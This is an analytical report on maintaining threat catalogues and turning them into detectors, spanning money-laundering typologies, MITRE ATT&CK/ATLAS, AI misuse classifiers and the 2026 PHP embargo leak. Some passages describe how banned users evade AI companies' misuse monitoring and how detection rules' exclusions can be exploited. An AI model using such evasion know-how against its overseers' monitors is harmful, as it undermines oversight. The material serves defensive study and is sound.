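Frequent changes also create work for users. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to revise their own rules by hand. Monthly revisions would leave them less time to test whether the rules catch anything. A sensible compromise is to add entries monthly but move, merge and split them only once or twice a year, with advance notice. ATLAS's version numbers, such as 2026.07, help with frequent releases because they show how old a copy is.

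### Extending MIT's mitigation taxonomy

Editors can also revise a taxonomy by comparing it with a large set of real cases. MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy groups 831 measures for reducing the likelihood or impact of AI risks into four categories with 23 subcategories. The measures come from 13 existing frameworks, which describe what organisations should do. This may differ from what happens after something goes wrong.

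*When AI Fails, What's Next?* extends that taxonomy with responses to real incidents. The researchers took one news article for each of 9,705 entries in the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. A language model extracted reported responses from 6,902 of the articles, then drafted categories for batches of responses. The researchers compared these draft categories with MIT's taxonomy and grouped those that didn't match.

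The revision of MIT's taxonomy added four categories and nine subcategories, bringing the totals to eight categories and 32 subcategories. The new categories cover restrictions on AI systems, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and avoidance or denial. For example, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, the order belonged under regulatory action, and OpenAI's decision to block ChatGPT in Italy belonged under restrictions. The original taxonomy could record a company's compliance but had no separate place for the regulator's action.

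The researchers also published a crosswalk that matches each new subcategory with the most similar ones in the old taxonomy, which makes it easier to judge how much is new. The added subcategories received between 37% and 42% of the labels in each collection, but the old taxonomy may have covered some of those responses. Older subcategories partly covered incident investigation, the most common addition. Only denial had no close match, and it received 288 of 23,994 labels, or 1.2%.

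Including denial also changed the taxonomy's purpose. Denying harm doesn't reduce risk, so it doesn't meet MIT's definition of a mitigation. The researchers therefore called their version a taxonomy of responses. Editors should announce this kind of change prominently, because otherwise readers might count denials as safety measures.

Gaps in the evidence carry over into the revised catalogue. Journalists hear about lawsuits more often than about a company retraining a model, so the new categories may give too much weight to public responses. The researchers also wrote rules for separating old subcategories from new ones, but the model and the human annotators were shown only the subcategory names, so the reported agreement between annotators doesn't test whether the rules work.

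### The delay from first use to entry

The most direct measure of a catalogue's lag is the time between a method's first known use and its entry in the catalogue. Editors often know only when someone first reported the method, and counting from that date makes the lag look shorter than it was.

"Query Public AI Services" covers attackers who use chatbots to research their targets. One example is Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group that used language models to identify think tanks and experts. The dates in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* and MITRE's records make it possible to reconstruct the delay:

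| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2024 | Microsoft publishes a report that the entry later cites |
| 11 March 2024 | MITRE retrieves the report |
| 25 March 2026 | MITRE creates the entry |
| 28 April 2026 | MITRE publishes it in version 19 |

The total delay was 26 months. The release schedule accounts for only the last month, so a monthly schedule alone would have made little difference. MITRE had the report within four weeks, but most of the delay came before anyone created the entry, perhaps because editors thought an existing entry was good enough. If so, defenders were better served than the 26-month figure suggests.

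A catalogue's rules for accepting entries can also create delay. MITRE adds a technique to ATT&CK only after someone has observed it in a real operation. ATLAS accepts research findings, so it can list a technique before criminals first use it. The delay is then negative, as a defender would want.

Reorganising a catalogue can greatly inflate the measured delay. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, lists "Disable or Modify Tools" among the techniques added in version 19. The oldest source cited in that entry dates from May 2009. Counting from then to April 2026 would give a delay of almost 17 years, although an earlier entry, "Impair Defenses", already covered the behaviour. The measure should include only entries that have no predecessor in the crosswalk.

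Recent methods can also make a catalogue look faster than it is. In December 2026, every recorded method that criminals first used in January 2026 will show a delay of less than a year, because any slower entries haven't been added yet. A fairer measure is the share of methods first used at least a year ago that the catalogue recorded within 12 months of first use. This measure still leaves out methods that nobody has discovered.

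### The share of cases under "other"

Every taxonomy needs a place for cases that fit no category. If the share of these cases rises, the categories may be going out of date. Using the extended response taxonomy, the model put only 67 of 6,893 records (1%) entirely under "other".

The taxonomy may still be incomplete despite this low figure. The model labelled each record as a whole, so a record with eight familiar responses and one strange one would not count as "other". Annotators can also force a case into a category that barely fits. In one record, a protester interrupted a company event, an executive replied dismissively, and someone removed the protester. The model labelled this as denial, although the researchers didn't consider it a meaningful response to an AI incident.

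Every case can fit a category even when no category covers the most important behaviour, as with the banned accounts. Editors should therefore read samples of the categorised cases as well as the cases under "other". When the share of cases under "other" changes, they should also check whether the annotators or their instructions have changed.

### Estimating the types nobody has recorded

A catalogue's records can partly show what it lacks. If many types of incident appear in it only once, there are probably other types it hasn't recorded yet.

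Consider a catalogue with 200 incidents of 40 types, of which 12 types have appeared once and six have appeared twice. The Good–Turing method, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type:

chance of a new type = types seen once / all incidents = 12 / 200 = 6%

The reason is that removing one incident leaves its type missing from the other 199 only if that incident was the type's only example. This is true of 12 of the 200 incidents, so 6% of them would have looked new if they had arrived last. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%.

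Chao1, a formula that the statistician Anne Chao developed and that ecologists use to estimate numbers of species, gives a minimum for the total number of types:

minimum number of types = types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice)

minimum number of types = 40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 40 + 144 / 12 = 52

By this estimate, the catalogue lacks at least 12 types. They would make up 23% of all types but only about 6% of incidents, or 0.5% each on average. The true number could be much higher, because extremely rare types are unlikely to appear in a sample of 200. A rare type may also be very harmful, so the missing types may cause more than 6% of the damage.

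Both results depend on how editors divide incidents into types and whether they catch duplicates. If they split a type with four incidents into four types with one each, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 6% to 8%, even though the incidents are the same. Duplicates lower both results. If six of the 12 incidents that are the only ones of their type were accidentally entered twice, the Good–Turing estimate would fall to about 3%, and Chao1 would give a minimum of only 41.5 types. A catalogue with as many duplicates as the OECD's monitor seems to have could look far more complete than it is.

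The methods also assume that incidents are independent draws from a fixed set of types, each with a constant chance of appearing. Adversaries change both the set and the chances when they invent techniques or abandon old ones, so an estimate based on last year's incidents can't account for techniques invented later.

Selective reporting causes a different problem, because neither formula can count a type of attack that has no chance of entering the records, such as one that victims never notice. Editors' interests can also distort the Good–Turing estimate. A batch of related cases, such as the Kosovo entries in the AI Incident Database, adds many incidents but few types, which lowers the estimate without making the catalogue more complete.

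Editors can test the estimate on their own records by calculating it from the first 150 incidents and then counting the new types among the next 50. An estimate of 6% predicts about three new types. If ten appear, the methods or the reporting have probably changed, and the editors should stop relying on the estimate. To look for attacks that never reach the catalogue, they would need a separate source, such as an AI company's private records, and could count how many types in it are missing from the catalogue.

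## How adversaries react to a published pattern, and how to share it

Offenders who read a catalogue entry can switch to a method that it doesn't describe. If enough of them switch, defenders could catch fewer people than they did before publishing the entry. But offenders also change their methods for other reasons, and keeping the entry secret wouldn't prevent those changes.

### Why offenders change their methods

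Some offenders read what governments publish. In Cochrane's *Typologies* (2023), a set of interviews with financial crime specialists, former London detective Tristram Hicks recalls that police found a copy of Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act in a drug dealer's bedside drawer. Hicks still doubts that criminals study typologies, and thinks they imitate more experienced criminals instead.

Offenders also learn from failed attempts. When a bank refuses a deposit, the customer learns something about the rule behind the refusal, even if nobody has published it. People who misuse AI can learn especially fast. A chatbot may refuse a request within seconds, and trying again takes almost no effort, whereas a launderer may lose the money in an account if the bank freezes it.

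Offenders sometimes change methods because they have found a better one. Scam compounds, for example, would probably have adopted translation tools even if no agency had written about the compounds.

When and where offenders change their behaviour can help separate these causes. If they are reading about a rule, even those whom no firm has blocked should change soon after publication. If they are learning from failed attempts, the change should start at the firms that use the rule. If they have found a better method, it should also spread in places where nobody published or blocked anything. A catalogue's keeper could sharpen the test by giving an indicator to member firms a few months before publishing it. If offenders change during those months, the publication can't be the cause, although a leak could be.

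### What is cheap to change and what is costly

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked the signs of a computer intrusion by how much trouble detecting them causes the intruder, in what he called the pyramid of pain. Hash values, which are codes that identify particular files, are at the bottom. They change so easily that many may not be worth tracking, according to Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*. IP addresses, the numerical addresses of computers on the internet, come next. Domain names, traces left on a machine and the intruder's tools are higher up, and the intruder's general behaviour is at the top. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) write in *Summiting the Pyramid* that detection is harder for adversaries to escape when it relies on signs higher in the pyramid.

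A similar ranking works for financial crime and AI misuse:

| What a rule looks for | In financial crime | In AI misuse | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier | An account number | A user account | Low |
| A surface detail | The amount of a deposit | The wording of a request | Low |
| A resource | A network of people who lend their accounts | Many accounts running at once | High |
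| A need | Turning proceeds into usable money | Reaching victims and getting paid | Very high |

A case in Western Australia shows how defenders can act on something a scheme needs. According to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit, a syndicate tried to move A$5.4 million in six weeks. The scheme included 1,879 cash deposits into 167 bank accounts. A list of those accounts would have been out of date as soon as the syndicate switched to others, but the syndicate still needed people to take cash to ATMs. They made 87 deposits at ATMs in Perth on one day. Analysts predicted the busiest locations so that police could respond while deposits were happening, and five people were arrested.

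The features that are hardest for offenders to change are often ones they share with everyone else. Every business turns its takings into usable money, so a rule based only on this would flag mostly legitimate businesses. A useful rule usually has to combine something offenders need to do with a more specific feature, which they can change. How hard a change is also depends on the offender, since a professional group that already controls 500 accounts can replace one far more easily than a beginner can.

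### What happened when the US announced what it was watching

US orders on property purchases are a good test of whether adversaries adapt, because the government announced exactly which transactions it wanted reported. In January 2016 FinCEN told title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in ownership, to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. The first of these geographic targeting orders covered purchases above $1 million in Miami-Dade and $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN later added 20 counties and lowered the threshold to $300,000.

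Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala wrote in their summary for ProMarket (2018) that the weekly value of corporate cash purchases fell by 66% after the first orders took effect. Purchases also fell outside the targeted counties, which they attributed to fear of further regulation.

Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used the same underlying data over a longer period and found no overall effect. They compared counties under the orders with counties that were not yet under them. Their main estimate is a fall of about 4% in the number of corporate cash purchases, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 12%. Only four of the 144 versions of the analysis they ran gave a statistically significant result.

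Collin and colleagues think the earlier study probably misidentified which buyers were companies. Such an error could also explain two of its odd results, the fall outside the targeted counties and a rise in cash purchases by buyers who were not companies. The later study is therefore more convincing, though its interval does not rule out a modest effect.

The two studies agree that there is little sign of evasion. If buyers had adjusted to the published thresholds, sales should have clustered just below them. Collin and colleagues found no such clustering, though they clearly saw New York buyers adjusting prices in response to property transaction taxes in the same data. They also found no shift towards trusts, which the orders didn't cover.

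This doesn't prove that launderers ignore announcements, because their purchases may be too small a part of the market to show up in the totals. Collin and colleagues favour the explanation that launderers had little to fear, because the authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the data. By mid-2019, 37% of the reported transactions involved someone who was also the subject of a suspicious activity report. Banks may routinely file reports on such buyers, but the figure fits the idea that suspicious buyers carried on as before.

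Britain's experience was different. *The End of Londongrad* (2025) studied a reform that made British property ownership more transparent. New purchases by companies registered in tax havens fell relative to purchases by other companies. The fall remained when the researchers left out the havens that Russians favour, so sanctions on Russia are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers found no strong evidence that buyers had switched to suspicious domestic companies. Some may have given up, or bought property abroad, where British data would not show it.

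Researchers may soon be able to test the American result again. The orders lapsed in February 2026, when a national rule replaced them, according to AML Intelligence. Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule Vacated Nationwide* explains that a federal court in Texas struck down that rule on 19 March. The court found that FinCEN had not shown why home purchases without a mortgage are suspicious as a category, and the government appealed in May, according to Texas Scorecard's *Court Strikes Down Federal Rule Mandating Spying on Non-Financed Home Transfers*. If the orders had been deterring launderers, corporate cash purchases should have risen while neither the orders nor the rule was in force.

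### Displacement, and what AI companies see after a ban

When offenders do react, they can usually switch to another method. Akartuna and colleagues used their network of laundering actions to simulate blocking some of them, and found that launderers could often take a different route, though the network can't show whether real launderers would. The new route can be slower, more expensive or easier to detect, so the researchers see some value in pushing launderers towards more detectable methods.

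AI companies have described similar behaviour in their threat reports. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Stop News, a Russian influence operation whose accounts it had previously banned, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The same report describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text, presumably because readers see them as a sign of AI writing. This change is at the bottom of the pyramid, and the network needed only a one-sentence request to make it.

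In a third case, from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to help edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's plan.

None of these cases shows that anyone changed course after reading a catalogue. Bans and refusals are enough to explain the first and third, and the second may reflect only common talk about AI prose. The reports also leave out anyone who adapted well enough to escape notice.

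### How much switching would make publication backfire

An invented example shows how the balance works. Suppose offenders commit 100 crimes a year with one method, and defenders catch 20. An agency then publishes the method. Defenders now catch 50% of the crimes that use it, but only 10% of those that use a new variant. If s is the share of offenders who switch to the variant, the number caught is:

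caught = 50 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 50 − 40s

If 40% of offenders switch, defenders catch 34, up from 20 before publication. If 80% switch, they catch 18. In this example, publication reduces the number caught only if more than 75% of offenders switch.

The example leaves out the cost of switching. Suppose 80 offenders abandon the old method, but ten of them give up crime because the variant is too expensive. Defenders catch ten of the 20 who stay and seven of the 70 who switch, for a total of 17, compared with 20 before. But undetected crimes also fall, from 80 to 73, so the public is better off even though the agency's figures look worse.

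The result also depends on how quickly offenders switch. If nobody switches for six months and then 80% do, defenders catch 25 in the first half of the year and nine in the second, for a total of 34, well above 20. Defenders might also learn to detect the variant during that time. However, the example assumes that publication creates no new offenders, and it ignores the innocent customers a new rule would flag.

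### The dispute over publishing

Cochrane interviewed five specialists, and most thought criminals would learn little from typologies. Hicks pointed out that academic papers and television dramas already explain how to launder money. Chris Mathers, a former Canadian undercover officer who posed as a launderer, said criminals were still using the same old techniques.

Publication can also reach people whom agencies would not think to invite to a private briefing. Ursula M'Crystal, a former South African police officer, gave the example of thieves who steal catalytic converters from cars for their precious metals. In many countries scrapyards have no duties under money laundering law, so they would not receive a warning meant for banks.

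According to the former US Treasury agent John Cassara, the authorities have known about the black market peso exchange, a way of laundering drug money, since the early 1970s. They have published reports and Congress has held hearings, yet criminals still use the method. Cassara blames weak enforcement, not too much openness. As with the American property orders, the offenders knew that the authorities were watching and apparently saw little reason to change their methods.

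Ross Delston, a lawyer and former US banking regulator, was more cautious. Delston argued that some methods are so simple that criminals who saw the details could change their behaviour enough to avoid the red flags. A detailed case could also reveal which bank employee noticed the crime, and some criminals would retaliate. But Delston complained that public typologies are too general to be much help, and proposed that financial intelligence units write longer ones and restrict who can read them.

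These are the opinions of five experienced people, and none of them measured anything. They also disagree less than they seem to. Hicks and Mathers were talking about methods, which criminals mostly know already, while Delston was worried about the details that give a criminal away. An agency can publish the methods and withhold those details.

The argument that criminals already know the methods is weaker for AI catalogues, which include attacks that only researchers have carried out. For these entries, an editor should ask whether defenders can use the description yet. If they can't, publishing the details mostly helps attackers.

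### Three levels of access

A catalogue can offer different readers different amounts of detail. The Z Casino case from Bangladesh could be divided like this:

| Who can read it | What they receive | In the Z Casino case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The method and its general signs | Gambling money passes through the accounts of apparent businesses |
| Members | Detailed indicators | The amounts, timing and combinations that should raise an alert |
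| Named partners | Data about particular people and accounts | The 51 account numbers |

The pyramid of pain justifies this division. Offenders can replace an account number quickly, so it is most useful to a few firms that can act on it at once. It is harder for offenders to do without a way to collect money from gamblers, so a description of that need stays useful even after they have read it.

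Restricting access means that fewer defenders can use the information. In the invented example, suppose the agency gives the indicators only to members. Defenders overall then catch 35% of crimes that use the old method instead of 50%, but only 20% of offenders switch to the variant. They catch 28 crimes that use the old method and two that use the variant, or 30 in total. Full publication would catch more only if fewer than half of offenders switched in response to it. An agency rarely knows this share in advance, which is a reason to start with members and see how many offenders switch.

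### Four sharing arrangements

Australia's Fintel Alliance, which AUSTRAC leads, uses all three levels. It publishes financial crime guides for everyone, including one on criminals who recruit international students to move money. It writes threat alerts for narrower audiences. An alert about people who buy citizenship or residency through investment went to the alliance's working groups and international partners. The most sensitive material stays with particular members. AUSTRAC's *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025) describes a project in which banks supplied records of cash deposits under legal notice. By combining the records, analysts found suspicious behaviour that had not been visible before and identified criminal networks.

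Banks use Singapore's COSMIC platform to exchange information about particular customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. When a customer's behaviour raises enough red flags, a bank can ask another bank about the customer or warn the others. Without such a system, a customer whom one bank turns away can start again at the next.

AI has two rough equivalents. MITRE started an incident-sharing scheme alongside ATLAS in 2024, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats.

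| Arrangement | Who joins | What they share | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fintel Alliance | About 30 banks, payment and gambling firms, police forces and agencies, at the invitation of AUSTRAC's chief executive | Intelligence, indicators and some customer data | AUSTRAC can demand data by legal notice |
| COSMIC | Six large banks at launch | Information about customers who show several red flags | A Singaporean statute permits sharing and protects banks that act carefully and in good faith |
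| ATLAS incident sharing | Organisations that submit incidents can seek membership | Anonymised accounts of AI incidents | No statute of its own |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | An agreement between members |

The main difference is in the last column. A statute allows a bank in Singapore to tell a competitor about a named customer. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act similarly protects financial institutions that exchange information about suspected laundering, but it doesn't cover an AI developer that warns another about a user. The developer has to consider privacy law and its promises to customers. Competition law could also be a problem if several developers agreed to refuse the same person. Descriptions of methods raise fewer of these difficulties than names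 do, which may be why AI companies find them easier to share.

The other limit is membership. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for helping with a recent expansion of ATLAS. Five are banks, and one of these, National Australia Bank, also belongs to the Fintel Alliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold many of the records of how people misuse chatbots, but they are not on the list. All three do belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

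Sharing names can also hurt innocent people. If one bank wrongly suspects a customer, that person could lose accounts at six banks, and a security researcher could lose access to every leading model because one AI company mistook them for a criminal. Members should therefore treat a warning as a reason to investigate for themselves, and tell each other when a suspicion turns out to be wrong.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

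A catalogue that marks a technique as low-risk should check it again when attackers' tools improve. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP in August 2026 through an OpenAI programme. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in, as *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026) explains. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif built working exploits with help from AI.

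Close to 100 vendors prepared fixes for critical PHP vulnerabilities under an embargo, an agreement to keep the details secret until everyone could publish together. After the details leaked (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*), PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. In their public notice, they reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or there was evidence of active exploitation (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*).

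One vendor, Chainguard, broke the embargo by publishing corrected software at 07:41, more than six hours early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, describes the dispute that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that they had seen only probing and attempts, with no confirmed success. Barnes sides with Adermann, partly because somebody is always probing, so probing alone can't justify ending an embargo.

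Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that exploitation attempts began on 17 October, before the first leaks, which Lorenc dates to 19 and 20 October. Either details had leaked earlier than Lorenc knew, or somebody had found the flaws independently. The second is quite possible, since Chainguard says it found the same problem in one night with an AI model and a basic prompt. Secrecy delays attacks for less time when other people can repeat a discovery so easily.

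Mass activity began only after the patches came out. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reported that some websites had shut down beforehand as a precaution. The world largely avoided a wave of hacked websites, and by December Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The mild outcome doesn't show whether Chainguard was right, because nobody knows what would have happened in those six hours otherwise. After the release, PHP's maintainers still had to repair an incomplete fix in November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

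Unlike a laundering method, a software flaw can be removed with a patch. When an attack on an AI system has a similar repair, the catalogue's keeper can set a date for publication. When no repair exists, the keeper can publish the general method and set a date to reconsider the restricted details. In either case, members should agree beforehand what counts as evidence of an attack, who can end the secrecy early and whom they must tell first. The PHP notice mentioned active exploitation, but Lorenc and Adermann were still arguing about what that meant after the patches were out.

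## How a catalogue entry becomes a detector

Before a bank can check its accounts against a typology, someone has to work out which data would show each warning sign, choose thresholds and decide who looks at the results. An AI company has to do the same with a description of misuse. Each step can lose part of the original meaning, and even a well-made detector may mostly flag innocent people.

### From a typology to an alert

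In phoenixing, a company's owners liquidate it to escape debts such as taxes and wages, then carry on the same business through a new company. In 2019, Australia's Fintel Alliance published indicators of phoenixing in labour hire and payroll firms. *Typological Risk Traceability* (Coppin, 2025), a Griffith University white paper, uses these indicators to illustrate a model with eight layers. A bank that records all eight layers can trace any detection rule back to the publication behind it.

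| Layer | In the phoenixing example |
|---|---|
| Source | AUSTRAC |
| Publication | The Fintel Alliance's 2019 indicators |
| Indicators | Directors change often; new companies resemble deregistered ones; several companies pay the same employees |
| Typology | Corporate phoenixing |
| Sub-typological risk | Moving a payroll from one short-lived company to the next; reusing a business's identity |
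| Risk assessment | Relevant to a bank with payroll firms as customers, but not to one without business accounts |
| Rule | One person is the sole director of three or more companies |
| Scenario | Several indicators appear together |

Coppin, a consultant on transaction monitoring, separates rules from scenarios because a single indicator rarely means much. For example, many honest people are the sole director of three companies. In the model, a rule only adds a fact to the customer's record. A scenario checks for several such facts together, and if they are all present, the system records a detection event. The bank can group or rank these events before turning any into alerts for an analyst.

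An invented scenario shows how this could work for phoenixing:

| Indicator | Data the bank needs | Test | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies pay the same employees | Wage payments, with dates and recipients | A new company pays at least 80% of the people whom a closed company paid in its last 60 days | 4 |
| A new company resembles a deregistered one | Names from the company register | The names are nearly identical | 3 |
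| One person controls several companies | Directors from the company register | Sole director of three or more companies | 2 |

A total of six points creates an alert. The analyst then checks whether the old company left debts behind and decides whether to send a suspicious activity report.

None of the three tests measures the intention to escape debts, which is what makes phoenixing wrong. An honest buyer who takes over a failed business and keeps its name and staff would score seven. An offender who changed the company's name and made a relative the director would score only four. If the new company used another bank, the old company's bank might see only that the wages had stopped.

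Recording the layers makes such losses easier to find. It also helps Australian banks satisfy their regulator, AUSTRAC, which expects them to show how their monitoring relates to their risks. In 2023 an Australian court ordered two Crown casinos to pay A$450 million, partly because their programmes against money laundering lacked appropriate risk assessments. But Coppin warns that a complete trace shows compliance on paper and doesn't guarantee that the rules catch anyone.

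### From a misuse pattern to an account review

Suppose a catalogue describes criminals who use a chatbot to build copies of a bank's login page and steal passwords. An AI company could turn this description into a detector in four stages:

| Stage | What the company does | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Writes a policy that defines the misuse | Variants that the catalogue's cases didn't include |
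| Examples | Labels conversations as misuse or harmless, including lookalikes such as a security team's training exercise | The methods of people whom nobody has caught |
| Classifier | Trains or instructs a model to score each conversation | The user's purpose, and any plan that the user splits between conversations |
| Account review | Combines an account's scores and has a person read the worst cases | Anything that happens elsewhere, such as whether the user ever put the page online |

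People may already disagree at the second stage. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems meant to predict harmful behaviour, annotators rated examples from 0 to 5, and their average agreement was 0.469, where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on such labels can't separate the category much more clearly than the annotators did.

The company also needs a threshold for the classifier's score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting it using only harmless traffic, based on how many cases reviewers can handle. If they have time for one harmless conversation in a thousand, the threshold is the score that only 0.1% of harmless conversations exceed. The company can do this without knowing how common misuse is. But with fewer reviewers, the threshold is higher and the classifier misses more misuse, however dangerous that misuse is.

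The detector can also change even if nobody edits the catalogue entry. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about online content in general, describes language models that label posts according to written policies. Recall differed by double digits between models. The researchers therefore keep every version of their policies and prompts, and test each model update on a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. An AI company that replaces the model behind its phishing classifier should do the same.

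### Why most alerts are false

Offenders are usually rare, so a small error rate among innocent people can produce far more alerts than the offenders do. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to offenders. Its main rule flags 90% of the offenders and 0.1% of everyone else. The company then adds a rule for a method that the main rule doesn't cover.

| | Offenders flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
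|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Further alerts from the extra rule | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Both rules | 95 | About 1,500 | 6% |

The extra rule increases both coverage and recall, but reviewers read 101 alerts for each of the five further offenders it finds, compared with about 12 for each offender the main rule finds. The extra reviewing might be worthwhile if those five people were planning attacks on hospitals, but probably not if they were sending spam.

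If the reviewers' time is fixed, adding the second rule could reduce the number of offenders the company catches. Suppose reviewers can read 1,090 alerts, the number the main rule produces. The two rules together produce about 1,595, and if reviewers read 1,090 of those at random, they would find about 65 offenders instead of 90. They could avoid this by reading the main rule's alerts first, but then they would never reach the alerts the new rule adds.

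*PreAct-Bench* gives the general formula, in which the base rate is the share of accounts that belong to offenders:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

At the main rule's base rate of 0.01%, its precision is 8%, as the table shows. In a test where half the accounts belonged to offenders, its precision would be 99.9%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, even though 11 of every 12 alerts would be false when a customer used the rule.

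*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with one attack per thousand interactions. A defence that wrongly stops 0.1% of legitimate interactions then has a precision of 47.4%. The paper recommends stating the assumed base rate and reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only important decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions. For example, a bank could check for a cloned voice when a caller asks to move money, but not when they ask about opening hours.

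Real alert queues can be worse than the example. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly two to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched a rule but came from activity with a legitimate business reason. In this last group, the behaviour the rules described wasn't enough to identify an attacker.

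### How rules narrow over time

The usual response to false alerts is to add an exclusion, so that a rule skips a particular harmless case. A bank whose cash deposit rule keeps flagging restaurants might exclude restaurants. This would save the analysts time, but launderers could then avoid the rule by buying a restaurant and depositing their cash through it.

Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of rules for detecting computer intrusions. They found that people added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. These counts are approximate. They come from an automated test, and one researcher who checked a sample of the additions it found confirmed about 83% of them.

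One rule detects programs that load a Windows component used for backup copies, as ransomware often does before it encrypts files. In October 2022 the rule's maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folder, where most software is installed, and left a comment asking users to replace this exclusion with the exact programs they had. The exclusion was still in the rule three and a half years later, so any organisation that had copied the rule without reading the comment would have the exclusion too.

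Of the 329 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques that Sigma covered, 84 had only one rule, and exclusions in those rules lasted just as long as in others. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that this is because analysts usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would make them reconsider the exclusion. Sigma's exclusions are also public, and an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those based on a file's name or location by choosing a suitable filename.

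Some rules do become broader again. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) examined Sigma and a collection from the software company Splunk. About 56% of rules changed what they detected at least once, and between a quarter and a third alternated between catching more attacks and causing fewer false alerts. If each exclusion expired unless someone renewed it, the narrowing would at least be deliberate. A coverage figure won't show the narrowing, because a rule with 30 exclusions counts the same as a rule with none.

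### What a coverage figure counts

Security companies often advertise how much of ATT&CK their products cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues tested what these figures mean. They collected the rules that three commercial products for monitoring individual computers used in October 2022, and compared them with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. They also examined Sigma's rules, but reported them separately because volunteers write them.

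| Rule set | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Even these figures overstate the products' practical coverage, because analysts are likely to look at alerts from lower-risk rules last, if at all. When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules that the vendors rated as high risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic.

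Fifty-three of the techniques had no coverage in any of the three products, usually for good reason. The researchers judged the available detection methods ineffective for 21 of them, and MITRE itself warned of this for 14. Others happen outside what the products can monitor, such as when an attacker reads about a company on social media. A vendor could write a rule for attackers who study a victim's website, but it would also flag ordinary visitors. A product with 100% coverage might therefore be worse than one with 55%.

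The researchers then looked for threats that the products were explicitly meant to detect, such as a particular piece of malware or a criminal group. They found 37 in the rules of at least two products. Of the 296 technique labels attached to these threats, 37 (12.5%) matched across products. For 19 of the threats, no two products shared a label. Nine threats appeared in all three products, and four of their 141 labels matched across all three.

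Some of this disagreement is real, because a criminal group does many things and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. But the products also labelled the same behaviour differently. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic's label meant the attacker was communicating with a computer under their control, while Splunk's meant the attacker was stealing data. An analyst could draw different conclusions about the same event depending on which product they used.

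Two products can also cover the same technique without detecting the same attacks. Carbon Black had 142 rules for attackers who run malicious code through a trusted system program, while between 10% and 13% of techniques in each product had only one rule, and the coverage figure counts both cases as covered. Rules detect procedures, the specific ways attackers carry out a technique, so a product could detect one procedure, miss 20 others and still count as covering the technique.

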